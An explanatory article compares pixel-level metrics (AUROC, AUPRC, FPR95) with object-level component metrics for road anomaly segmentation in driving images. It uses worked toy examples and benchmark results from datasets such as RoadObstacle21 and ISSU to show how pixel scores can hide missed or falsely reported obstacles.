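# Pixel-level versus object-level metrics in road anomaly segmentation

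## What does a road anomaly detector output, and what can be scored?

Road anomaly segmentation, which some papers call out-of-distribution segmentation, is the task of marking the pixels in a driving image that show something absent from the perception model's training data, such as a deer, a lost tyre or a cardboard box in the lane. Researchers score detectors in two ways. Pixel-level metrics measure how well a detector ranks anomalous pixels above normal ones, and object-level metrics count the obstacles it found, missed and falsely reported. A vehicle has to brake for a tyre however few pixels the tyre covers, and it should not brake for a manhole cover. So the practical question about any published score is what we can infer from it about obstacles the detector missed entirely or falsely reported.

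Road anomaly detection is needed because an ordinary semantic segmentation network labels every pixel with a class from a fixed list. Most work on the task starts from the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes. The list has no "none of these" option, so the network has to assign an unfamiliar object to one of the known classes, and it often shows no sign of doubt. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a then state-of-the-art network labelling a tiger as a person with high confidence. Everyday objects matter more on real roads. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) cites US traffic reports that attribute about 150 deaths a year to lost cargo.

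### From score map to mask to components

An anomaly detector outputs an anomaly score for each pixel in addition to the class labels. A higher score means that the detector rates the pixel as more anomalous. The scores form the anomaly score map, an array the size of the image.

The simplest recipe uses the class probabilities that the segmentation network already computes. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of class *c* at some pixel, the score is

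score = 1 − max *p*(*c*), taking the maximum over all known classes.

The anomaly score of a pixel is one minus its highest class probability. A patch of asphalt with probability 0.98 for "road" scores 0.02, while a pixel on a tyre, with 0.45 for "car" and 0.30 for "road", scores 0.55. This method can miss an anomaly when the network is confident in the wrong class. If the network assigns a tiger's pixels probability 0.97 for "person", they score 0.03, almost the same as the asphalt.

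Newer methods compute the score differently. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) prompts a general-purpose segmentation model to outline the road, converts its output at each pixel into a confidence between 0 and 1, and subtracts that confidence from 1, so pixels with low road confidence score high. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each location's image features would be among the known classes, and assigns a high score where that likelihood is low. These scores have different ranges and cannot be compared directly across methods, but this does not affect pixel-level metrics, which depend only on how the pixels in a map rank by score.

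Extracting obstacles from a score map requires a pixel threshold, δ. Labeling every pixel with a score above δ as anomalous produces a binary mask. Varghese and colleagues set δ to 0.5 because their scores are mostly close to 0 or 1. Delić and colleagues choose the value that best balances pixel precision and recall on validation images.

The last step groups the marked pixels into components, which are connected patches of anomalous pixels. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) treats each pixel as having eight neighbours, so two patches that touch only at a corner form one component. Grouping the pixels in the human annotation the same way gives the true components. A missed obstacle is a true component that the predicted mask does not cover well enough. A hallucinated obstacle is a predicted component where there is no anomaly. Varghese and colleagues show typical hallucinations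 from their detector before clean-up: manhole covers, strips along the road edge, small isolated specks and the bonnet of the camera car.

Components are only a stand-in for objects. Sheep that overlap in the image merge into one component, and a cow behind a signpost can split into two. Chan and colleagues accept this, arguing that individual objects are not relevant to anomaly detection and that covering the anomalous regions is what matters. *OoDIS* (2024) disagrees, arguing that per-pixel output does not provide enough information for tracking or navigation. Its benchmark requires detectors to separate individual objects, so it needs a label for each object, which a plain anomaly mask lacks.

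### Counting pixels

In a toy image, the road covers 1,000 pixels. A tyre occupies 40 of them and a small box 10, which leaves 950 pixels of normal road. With δ at 0.5, the detector's mask has two patches on the road. One covers 36 pixels of the tyre and 9 pixels of the asphalt beside it. The other covers 15 pixels of a manhole cover. Every pixel of the box scores below 0.5, so the mask leaves the box out.

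Comparing mask and annotation pixel by pixel gives four counts:

- True positives (TP) are anomalous pixels that the mask marks, here 36.
- False negatives (FN) are anomalous pixels that the mask leaves out, here 4 on the tyre and 10 on the box.
- False positives (FP) are normal pixels that the mask marks, here 9 beside the tyre and 15 on the manhole cover.
- True negatives (TN) are the remaining 926 normal pixels.

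Three ratios follow from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are anomalous. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous pixels that the mask marks. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that the mask marks. Because most pixels in a road image are normal, even a low false positive rate can mean more false positives than true positives.

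With δ lowered to 0.3, the mask covers the whole tyre and 6 pixels of the box, but it also covers 92 normal pixels, some of them on a crack in the asphalt.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 36 | 46 |
| False negatives | 14 | 4 |
| False positives | 24 | 92 |
| True negatives | 926 | 858 |
| Precision | 60% | 33% |
| Recall | 72% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.7% |

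Lowering the threshold δ can only add pixels to the mask, so recall and false positive rate never fall, while precision can rise or fall. The number of components can also rise or fall, because lowering δ creates new patches, like the one on the crack, and merges existing ones. If the patch around the tyre spreads to the manhole cover, the two become one component, and the hallucination that was separate at δ = 0.5 becomes part of an imprecise detection of the tyre.

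The counts at δ = 0.5 also show that pixel-level metrics don't distinguish errors at an object's edge from whole objects missed or falsely detected. Of the 14 false negatives, 4 lie along the edge of a tyre that the detector found, and 10 make up an entire box that it missed. Of the 24 false positives, 9 are spill and 15 form an obstacle that does not exist. Pixel recall and precision would be the same if all 14 missing pixels lay along the edges of well-detected objects. Counting by component gives one obstacle found, one missed and one falsely detected.

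### Where each metric takes its measurement

The two families read the detector's output at different stages.

| Stage | What it contains | What researchers measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Score map | a number per pixel | AUROC, AUPRC, FPR95 |
| Mask at one δ | a yes or no per pixel | precision, recall, false positive rate |
| Components of that mask | connected patches | sIoU, PPV, component F1 |

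AUROC and AUPRC summarise the pixel ratios over every possible threshold δ, and FPR95 is the false positive rate at the δ where recall reaches 95 percent. None of the three requires choosing a working threshold. The component metrics do, because they score one particular mask. sIoU measures how well predictions cover a true component, PPV measures how much of a predicted component is really anomalous, and component F1 combines the counts of found, missed and false components. Comparing the two families therefore also compares a detector's whole range of possible masks with a single mask from that range, which makes any disagreement between them harder to interpret.

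*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) gives the usual reason for reporting component metrics, which is that pixel-level metrics may not penalise a model for missing a small anomaly, even an important one. Pixel-level metrics remain standard, however, and Delić and colleagues report AUPRC and FPR95 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets in 2026.

### Void pixels and pooled counts

Two conventions decide which pixels enter the counts and how images combine.

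Annotators label some pixels void, and the evaluation ignores predictions there. The benchmark page for *Segment Me If You Can*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, shows an image in which a horse-drawn carriage is the anomaly, while the gaps inside the carriage and the unfamiliar parasols and chairs in the background are void. In their obstacle dataset, everything off the road is void, so a detector isn't penalized for marking a hedge or a shop front there. In their anomaly dataset, annotators label familiar surroundings as normal wherever they appear, so the same mistake produces false positives. Hallucinated obstacles in the obstacle dataset can therefore only be things on the road, such as cracks, wet patches and leaves.

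The second convention is to pool the pixels of all test images and compute recall once, instead of averaging the recall of each image. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, pool the pixels because this reduces the influence of variation between images and reflects performance over the entire dataset. Chan and colleagues also define their pixel counts over the full set. Pooling helps when images have few or no anomalous pixels. If an image's only obstacle has 18 pixels, each pixel changes its recall by more than five percentage points, and recall is undefined for an image with no anomaly.

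Pooled recall can be high even when the detector misses a whole object. Suppose the toy image is joined by a second one, in which a cow fills 950 pixels and the detector finds all of them. The average of the two recalls is 86 percent, but the pooled recall is 986 out of 1,000, or 98.6 percent, even though the detector still misses the box. Pooling also means that one δ has to serve every image, whatever the light or the road surface. *OoDDINO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of most existing methods, since objects and scenes vary too much for a fixed threshold to classify pixels accurately, and proposes thresholds that adapt to each region.

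### The test sets

The effect of these conventions depends on the size of the anomalies and how much of each image is scored. Most of the evidence on the two metric families comes from three test sets. Chan and colleagues built RoadAnomaly21 from web photographs, with anomalies anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21 mostly from their own pictures of objects placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany. They made the third, LostAndFound test-NoKnown, by filtering test data from *Lost and Found* (2016), a collection of stereo video sequences of small road hazards. They removed scenes whose obstacles were children or bicycles, which Cityscapes already covers.

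| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound test-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 327 | 1,043 |
| True components | 262 | 388 | 1,709 |
| Anomalous pixels, share of all pixels | 13.83% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Normal pixels, share of all pixels | 82.17% | 39.08% | 15.31% |
| Void pixels, share of all pixels | 4.0% | 60.8% | 84.6% |
| Prevalence (anomalous share of evaluated pixels) | 14.4% | 0.31% | 0.78% |

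The last two rows are derived from the ones above them. Chan and colleagues report anomalous pixels as a share of the whole image, including void pixels, and by that measure RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound test-NoKnown look equally sparse. When void pixels are excluded, anomalous pixels are about two and a half times as common in LostAndFound test-NoKnown as in RoadObstacle21. They are much more common in RoadAnomaly21, where they make up roughly one in seven evaluated pixels.

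Component sizes vary even more. In RoadAnomaly21 they range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, and the largest covers more than a third of its image. (The size analysis counts 259 components, while the results tables count 262.) In RoadObstacle21 they range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest obstacle contributes about 4,300 times as many pixels to the pool as the smallest, although each counts as one component. The mean component covers 4.12 percent of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.10 percent in RoadObstacle21. In both sets the standard deviation is well above the mean, which suggests many small anomalies and a few very large ones.

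The images in a dataset limit what any metric can show. Every RoadAnomaly21 image contains at least one anomaly, so results on it give little information about false alarms on empty roads, which make up most driving. In 59 of its 100 images, the only anomalies are animals. RoadObstacle21 has 31 kinds of object on surfaces from gravel to brick, and a detector can flag a cracked or wet surface as an anomaly. LostAndFound test-NoKnown has by far the most components but only seven kinds of obstacle in 12 scenes. Many of its images are nearly identical neighbouring video frames, with up to 18 from a single sequence in one example that Chan and colleagues show. A detector that misses a piece of cargo in one frame may miss it in many others, and each miss counts as a separate missed component.

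## How do AUROC and AUPRC score pixels?

AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The two can differ widely on the same score map, mainly because anomalous pixels are rare.

### Two curves from ten pixels

Suppose a test set has ten pixels, four anomalous and six normal. The table lists them from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the pixel ratios for a threshold δ just below that pixel's score, so the mask contains that pixel and all above it.

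| Score | True label | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | anomalous | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | anomalous | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | normal | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.70 | anomalous | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.60 | normal | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.50 | normal | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | anomalous | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.30 | normal | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.20 | normal | 100% | 83% | 44% |
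| 0.10 | normal | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The curve of recall against false positive rate, known as the ROC curve, starts at zero on both axes. Going down the table, it rises by a quarter at each anomalous pixel and moves right by a sixth at each normal pixel. The area under it therefore consists of six strips, one per normal pixel, each as tall as the recall at that row:

AUROC = (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 83.3%

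On the precision-recall curve, recall increases only at the anomalous pixels. Each of the four adds a strip a quarter wide and as tall as the precision at its row:

AUPRC = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 83.0%

This sum is a stepwise version of the integral of precision over recall, which is how Shoeb and colleagues define AUPRC. AUPRC is also called "average precision" because it is the precision a mask would have, on average, if we picked an anomalous pixel at random and set δ just below its score.

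AUROC can be read as a probability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, as Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) note in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. In the table the four anomalous pixels outrank 6, 6, 5 and 3 normal pixels. That makes 20 of the 24 possible pairs, or 83.3 percent again. (A tied pair counts as half.)

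The two areas are almost equal here because the classes are almost balanced. Suppose there are ten normal pixels at each normal score instead of one, 60 in total. AUROC is still 83.3 percent, because the false positive rate is a share of the normal pixels and stays the same at every threshold. But precision at the third anomalous pixel falls from 3/4 to 3/13, and at the fourth from 4/7 to 4/34, so AUPRC drops to 58.7 percent even though the detector ranks pixels just as well as before.

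### From false positive rate to precision

The effect of prevalence follows from the definition of precision. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Out of *N* evaluated pixels, π*N* are anomalous and the mask marks πR*N* of those. It also marks (1 − π)F*N* normal pixels. So

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Dividing through by π gives a version that is easier to use:

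precision = R / (R + *k*F), where *k* = (1 − π) / π

Here *k* is the number of normal pixels per anomalous pixel. For RoadObstacle21, *k* is about 326, based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish. At a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, precision on that dataset is 0.95 / (0.95 + 3.26), or about 23 percent. On RoadAnomaly21, where *k* is about 6, precision at the same recall and false positive rate is 94 percent.

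| | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound test-NoKnown | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pixels per anomalous pixel (*k*) | 326 | 128 | 5.9 |
| Precision at 95% recall and 1% false positive rate | 23% | 43% | 94% |
| False positive rate at which precision is 50%, at 95% recall | 0.29% | 0.74% | 16% |
| AUPRC of a random detector | 0.31% | 0.78% | 14.4% |
| AUROC of a random detector | 50% | 50% | 50% |

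A detector that assigns scores at random marks the same share of anomalous and normal pixels at any threshold, so R equals F, the same formula gives a precision of π, and the AUPRC equals the prevalence. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same value, by convention, for a detector that gives everything the same score. Hermary and colleagues tested the relationship with 100 random simulations at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. Average AUPRC rose roughly in line with the share of anomalies, while average AUROC stayed near 50 percent. One common test for image classifiers treats nine of ten image classes as anomalous, and random guessing on it has an AUPRC of about 90 percent.

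AUPRC values from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Chan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 17.7 percent on RoadAnomaly21 for an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. That is barely better than chance on RoadAnomaly21, but it would be nearly 60 times the random level on RoadObstacle21. Similar values can also reflect very different false positive rates. Maximized entropy, a method that trains the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects, has an AUPRC of 85.5 percent on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1 percent on RoadObstacle21. To produce the same precision-recall curve on both datasets, a detector needs a false positive rate about 55 times lower on RoadObstacle21 at every level of recall.

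Dividing AUPRC by the random level doesn't make scores comparable across datasets. Embedding density, which scores a pixel by how unlikely its image features are, has an AUPRC of 37.5 percent on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.8 percent on RoadObstacle21. Both are a little over 2.5 times the random level. But a perfect detector would score about 7 times the random level on RoadAnomaly21 and 327 times on RoadObstacle21, so embedding density is much further from perfect on RoadObstacle21.

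### Who still reports AUROC

Chan and colleagues made AUPRC their main pixel-level metric because it emphasises the minority class and their pixel classes are very unbalanced. The imbalance is greater in RoadObstacle21 than in RoadAnomaly21. They added FPR95 for safety and left out AUROC without arguing against it. Shoeb and colleagues state the usual objection to AUROC, that the large number of normal pixels influences it too much.

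Some papers still report AUROC. *OoDDINO* (2025) does so because AUROC measures discrimination regardless of class imbalance. It reports AUROC only for RoadAnomaly, the older set of 60 web images that Chan and colleagues extended into RoadAnomaly21. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) report AUROC for their detector VL-Anomaly, which uses text descriptions of the known classes to suppress false alarms. They compare VL-Anomaly with Mask2Anomaly, which it builds on, and ODIN, an older method based on class probabilities.

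| Detector | Test images | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation | 93.6% | 46.0% |
| VL-Anomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| OoDDINO with RPL | RoadAnomaly | 98.7% | 87.1% |
| OoDDINO with RbA | RoadAnomaly | 98.9% | 95.2% |

RPL and RbA are existing detectors that supply OoDDINO's score maps. Switching between them changes AUROC by 0.2 points and AUPRC by 8 points. On the Fishyscapes images, a random detector's AUPRC would be about 0.3 percent. ODIN's AUROC of 86.3 percent on these images looks respectable, but hardly any of the pixels it ranks highest are anomalous. ODIN's scores depend on the underlying network. With a different network, Chan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 15.5 percent on the same validation set.

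The AUROC figures that He and colleagues give for RoadAnomaly21 warrant caution. They list Mask2Anomaly with an FPR95 of 14.6 percent and an AUROC of 99.7 percent, which cannot both describe the same set of scores. An FPR95 of 14.6 percent means that recall stays below 95 percent until the false positive rate reaches 14.6 percent. The area above the ROC curve is then at least 0.05 × 0.146, or about 0.007, so AUROC can be at most 99.3 percent. The test labels are private, so the AUROC probably comes from the dataset's few public validation images and the FPR95 from the test set. Private labels may also be part of why AUROC is still reported mainly on older datasets, where anyone can compute it.

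### 87,499 points among 194 million

The contrast grows as anomalies become rarer. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) detects road anomalies in point clouds from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It scores points rather than pixels, but the metrics work the same way. Of the 193,879,969 points in its evaluation, 87,499 are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. A random detector would therefore have an AUPRC of 0.045 percent.

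ReinSeg has an AUROC of 97.24 percent and an AUPRC of 35.67 percent. REL, an earlier lidar detector, has an AUROC of 97.12 percent but an AUPRC of only 10.68 percent, according to its own paper. ReinSeg's AUROC means that, on average, 2.76 percent of normal points score higher than an anomalous point, which is more than five million points. At the threshold that captures 95 percent of the anomalous points, ReinSeg marks about 83,000 anomalous points and 20.55 million normal ones, so its precision is 0.4 percent.

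Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of adding camera images to the same lidar detector, using the same training budget and test points for each.

| How the detector uses the camera images | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Projects lidar points into the two front cameras | 97.35% | 31.76% |
| Does the same and adds a summary of all eight views | 97.26% | 33.38% |
| Retrieves relevant image content from all eight views (ReinSeg) | 97.24% | 35.67% |

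AUROC ranks the three versions in the opposite order from AUPRC. Retrieval improved the top of the ranking, but the ranking as a whole got slightly worse. The AUROC differences are tiny, so they are weak evidence that the first version ranks points better overall. However, a difference of 0.11 percentage points means that about 210,000 more normal points outrank the average anomalous one.

### Does AUPRC suit rare anomalies better?

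Many papers say that it does. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's 2015 work for the point that even a large improvement on the rare class may hardly change AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general claim is wrong. They rewrite both areas in terms of the false positive rate:

AUROC = 1 − mean of F(*t*)

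AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of F(*t*) / M(*t*)

The mean is over the anomalous pixels, *t* is a pixel's score, F(*t*) is the false positive rate with the threshold at that score, and M(*t*) is the share of all pixels that the mask marks at that threshold. Since π is fixed for a given dataset, the division by M(*t*) is the only difference between the metrics that matters when comparing two detectors. M(*t*) is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, whereas AUROC weights them equally at all thresholds.

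In the ten-pixel example from earlier, two anomalous pixels, with scores 0.70 and 0.40, each rank directly below a normal one. Swapping either with the normal pixel ranked above it puts one more of the 24 pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises from 83.3 to 87.5 percent. AUPRC rises from 83.0 to 89.3 percent if we fix the upper mistake, but only to 85.4 percent if we fix the lower one. McDermott and colleagues prove that, whatever the prevalence, AUROC rises equally for every such swap, while AUPRC rises more for swaps at higher scores.

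They conclude that the choice should depend on which errors do more harm. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse, as in cancer screening, because the mistakes that matter are positives with low scores. When false positives are worse, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, they recommend AUPRC. If no particular use is specified, they prefer AUROC because there is no reason to value correcting one mistake over another.

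They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and they list the Fishyscapes benchmark among them. Another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper on the two curves, which argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance but does not say that the area under it is the better metric. The area combines all the trade-offs shown by the curve into one number, with a fixed weight for each.

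Guidance on medical models takes a similar position. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading and warns against confusing class imbalance with the cost of errors. It adds that AUPRC is usually lower because it measures something else, not because AUROC is too high. That is correct, since an AUROC of 97 percent means the same thing at any prevalence, but it is a mistake to read it as the share of marked pixels that are correct.

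*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for rare classes because even a small false positive rate can mean that many of the detections are false. It also rejects AUPRC, because the goal is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false detections under a fixed limit, and AUPRC does not impose such a limit.

Neither half of McDermott and colleagues' advice neatly fits road anomaly detection, because missing a tyre and braking for a shadow are both dangerous. Their argument for using AUROC when misses are harmful also assumes that users will choose a low threshold. On RoadObstacle21, users can lower the threshold only a little, because a false positive rate of 1 percent already adds more than three false pixels for every obstacle pixel in the data, and 10 percent adds more than thirty. Yet 90 percent of the ROC plot's width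 covers false positive rates above 10 percent. This is a good reason to prefer AUPRC for sparse obstacles, though it depends on the harm from false alarms as well as on the obstacles' rarity. The reason is much weaker on RoadAnomaly21, which has six normal pixels for every anomalous one.

AUPRC has its own weakness, in that it hardly distinguishes a detector that nearly finds an obstacle from one that misses it completely. Suppose a detector on RoadObstacle21 ranks nearly all anomalous pixels well, but 40 percent of normal pixels outrank those of one small box. Precision at the box's pixels is then about 0.8 percent. If a better detector reduces the 40 percent to 5 percent, precision there rises only to about 6 percent, while the box's contribution to AUROC rises from 60 to 95 percent.

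McDermott and colleagues also warn that when data mixes groups with different prevalence, AUPRC can favour the group with the higher prevalence. They prove that, if scores in the lower-prevalence group are perfectly calibrated and positives there become rare enough, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly lie in the other group. In simulations with positive rates of 5 and 1 percent, selecting for AUPRC favoured the 5 percent group and, in one version, lowered the AUROC of the 1 percent group. Selecting for AUROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets about people, the effect grew with the gap in prevalence, and results were mixed where prevalence was similar. By analogy, AUPRC computed over pooled road images could favour scenes in which anomalies fill more of the view, but these experiments did not involve images.

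### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so at any prevalence, they don't measure how sensitive the mask is to small changes in the threshold. If we rescaled the ten pixels' scores to between 0.500 and 0.510, neither area would change, but a threshold error of 0.005 could then change half the mask.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) argues that this matters in practice because a deployed system has to use one threshold on unseen data. An AUROC of 100 percent guarantees only that some perfect threshold exists for the test data. The paper proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under two curves, the false positive rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. Lower is better, and a detector gets a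 low AUTC by scoring normal inputs near 0 and anomalous ones near 1.

AUROC and AUTC can rank the same two detectors differently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN and SNGP, which flag whole images, on photographs from a dataset that neither had trained on. ODIN had the better AUROC, 99.11 against 97.38 percent, but SNGP had the better AUTC, 26.42 against 33.57 percent, where lower is better. AUTC is less practical for road scenes because it assumes scores between 0 and 1 and changes when the scores are rescaled. A comparison between road detectors with different score ranges would therefore depend partly on how each detector's scores were converted to that range.

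## What does FPR95 say about missed obstacles?

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the highest threshold δ where recall is at least 95 percent, one point on the ROC curve. To compute it, we lower δ until the mask contains 95 percent of the anomalous pixels in the test set, then measure the share of normal pixels the mask also contains.

In the ten-pixel example, the mask has to include all four anomalous pixels to reach 95 percent recall, because three give only 75 percent. The fourth scores 0.40, and three of the six normal pixels score higher, so FPR95 is 50 percent. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0, and a random detector has an FPR95 of 95 percent at any prevalence, so a value above 95 percent is worse than chance at that threshold.

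Chan and colleagues argue that FPR95 is relevant to safety because it indicates how many false positives are necessary to guarantee a desired recall. Fixing recall first and then measuring false alarms makes sense for a vehicle that must not miss obstacles. But the guarantee covers 95 percent of the anomalous pixels, which can be very different from 95 percent of the obstacles.

### The hardest 5 percent

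The threshold δ is the score of the anomalous pixel just above the lowest-scoring 5 percent. Those 5 percent can have any scores below δ without changing FPR95.

The toy test set has a tyre of 40 pixels, a box of 10 and a cow of 950. Suppose a detector ranks the whole cow above every normal pixel, but ranks the tyre and the box below every normal pixel. The cow makes up exactly 95 percent of the 1,000 anomalous pixels, so FPR95 is 0, a perfect result, although the detector has missed two of the three obstacles. If the box were one pixel larger, the cow would make up only 94.9 percent. To reach 95 percent, the mask would then need a pixel from the tyre or the box, and every normal pixel ranks above those, so FPR95 would be 100 percent.

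The jump is less abrupt if the missed pixels score like ordinary road. Let *m* be the share of the anomalous area that the detector misses, and suppose it ranks the rest above nearly all normal pixels. To reach 95 percent recall, the mask has to include a fraction (*m* − 0.05) / *m* of the missed pixels. Because these score like normal pixels, it picks up the same fraction of the normal ones:

FPR95 ≈ 1 − 0.05 / *m*, when *m* is above 5%

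| Missed share of anomalous area (*m*) | FPR95 if missed pixels score like normal ones | FPR95 if they score below all normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 6% | 17% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |

Five percent of the anomalous area can hold many obstacles. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images, each either 1280 × 720 or 2048 × 1024 pixels. Even if all were the smaller size, they would contain about 12.7 million anomalous pixels. Five percent of that is 637,000 pixels, enough for 99 objects of 80 by 80 pixels. In RoadObstacle21, 5 percent of the obstacle area equals about 19 obstacles of average size, or many more small ones.

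Small obstacles are also the ones detectors tend to miss. Chan and colleagues sorted the true components by size and found that detectors more often missed every pixel of the small ones. A low FPR95 is therefore weak evidence that a detector finds every obstacle.

Maximized entropy has an FPR95 of 0.8 percent on RoadObstacle21, yet the mask that the benchmark derives from its scores covers 136 of the 388 obstacles too poorly to count as detections, even at the lenient overlap threshold τ of 0.25. Some of those obstacles may appear in the larger mask used to compute FPR95, because the benchmark's mask uses a stricter score threshold δ. But that larger mask has a precision of only about 27 percent, so nearly three in four of its pixels are road.

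### Road inpainting on 45 obstacles

The jump is clear in the benchmark's RoadObstacle21 validation set, which has 30 images and 45 obstacles. Road inpainting is a detector that erases patches of road, fills them in and compares the result with the original image. Its AUPRC and mean component F1 are close to those of maximized entropy, but the two methods' FPR95 values are at opposite ends of the scale.

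| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean component F1 | Obstacles missed (τ = 0.25) | False components (τ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 94.4% | 0.4% | 62.3% | 12 | 19 |
| Road inpainting | 90.4% | 98.9% | 61.6% | 17 | 14 |
| Image resynthesis | 70.3% | 1.3% | 15.1% | 25 | 105 |
| Ensemble | 4.7% | 98.3% | 4.6% | 42 | 8 |

A method can have both an AUPRC of 90.4 percent and an FPR95 of 98.9 percent because AUPRC averages precision over all anomalous pixels. If 5 percent of those pixels rank at the very bottom, AUPRC drops by only about five points.

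FPR95 and AUPRC together give a rough size for the missed area. FPR95 shows that at least 5 percent of obstacle pixels score no higher than almost all road pixels. AUPRC puts this share at about 10 percent at most, since a larger share would bring AUPRC below 90.4. Neither metric shows how many obstacles the missed area contains.

There are so few obstacles that missing one or two can determine the FPR95. Five percent of the obstacle area equals just over two obstacles of average size, so FPR95 might jump from near 0 to close to 100 when a detector misses three obstacles instead of two. Road inpainting has an FPR95 of 47.1 percent on the full RoadObstacle21 test set. On LostAndFound test-NoKnown, its FPR95 is 35.7 percent and its AUPRC is 83.0 percent, the highest AUPRC of the 11 detectors that Chan and colleagues tested.

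The other two rows show that FPR95 is a poor guide to the number of errors. Image resynthesis, which rebuilds the image from the predicted classes and looks for differences, has an excellent FPR95 of 1.3 percent, but its mask misses 25 of the 45 obstacles and contains 105 false components. The ensemble has nearly the same FPR95 as road inpainting but misses 42 obstacles, while road inpainting misses 17.

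### Undetected objects in the ISSU dataset

A larger study, *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025), gives direct evidence of what causes very high FPR95 values. It introduces ISSU, a set of Indian road scenes whose anomalies are objects on the road or within two metres of it that could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. The table shows results for detectors trained on Cityscapes, tested on the 980 still images and scored over the whole scene.

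| Detector | Trained with outlier data | AUPRC | FPR95 | Recall at 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | no | 3.6% | 55.7% | 5.1% |
| DaCUP | no | 5.2% | 50.7% | 16.4% |
| PixOOD | no | 11.4% | 73.7% | 33.2% |
| RbA | no | 43.3% | 97.3% | 70.5% |
| RbA | yes | 56.4% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| UNO | yes | 55.5% | 93.0% | 79.2% |

The RbA method, short for "rejected by all", marks regions that don't fit any known class. *RbA* (Nayal et al., 2023) found that outlier data, which are extra training examples of unfamiliar objects, improve the method's detection of unknown objects.

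DaCUP and JSR-Net have the best FPR95 scores in the table but the worst AUPRC, which closely tracks component F1 on this dataset. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, JSR-Net finds 5.1 percent of the anomalous pixels, about what random scores would achieve. Both detectors do far better when the evaluation covers only the road.

To find out why RbA's FPR95 was so high, Laskar and colleagues set the threshold δ to the value that gives 95 percent recall and coloured each pixel by whether the mask was right. In their examples, the mask for RbA without outlier data covers most of the image, yet some anomalies still lie partly or wholly outside it. They conclude that undetected objects are the main cause of the high values, because a threshold low enough to include "hard" anomalies also includes many pixels of known classes. The examples are selected images, so they do not show what share of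 objects RbA misses.

The ROC curves support the explanation. With outlier data, RbA and UNO reach a recall of 80 percent at a false positive rate of 15 percent or less. The curves are then flat, because lowering δ adds normal pixels to the mask but almost no anomalous ones. Recall begins to rise again only at what Laskar and colleagues call a critical operating point, beyond which the mask includes anomalies it had missed.

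The flat stretch means the detectors give these objects lower anomaly scores than most of the normal scene, so a slightly lower threshold would not recover them. If the missing pixels had scored like ordinary background, recall would have climbed steadily. One plausible reason for the low scores is that both detectors build on Mask2Former, a network that classifies whole regions instead of separate pixels. If the network assigns an object's region to a known class, all of the object's pixels can get low scores.

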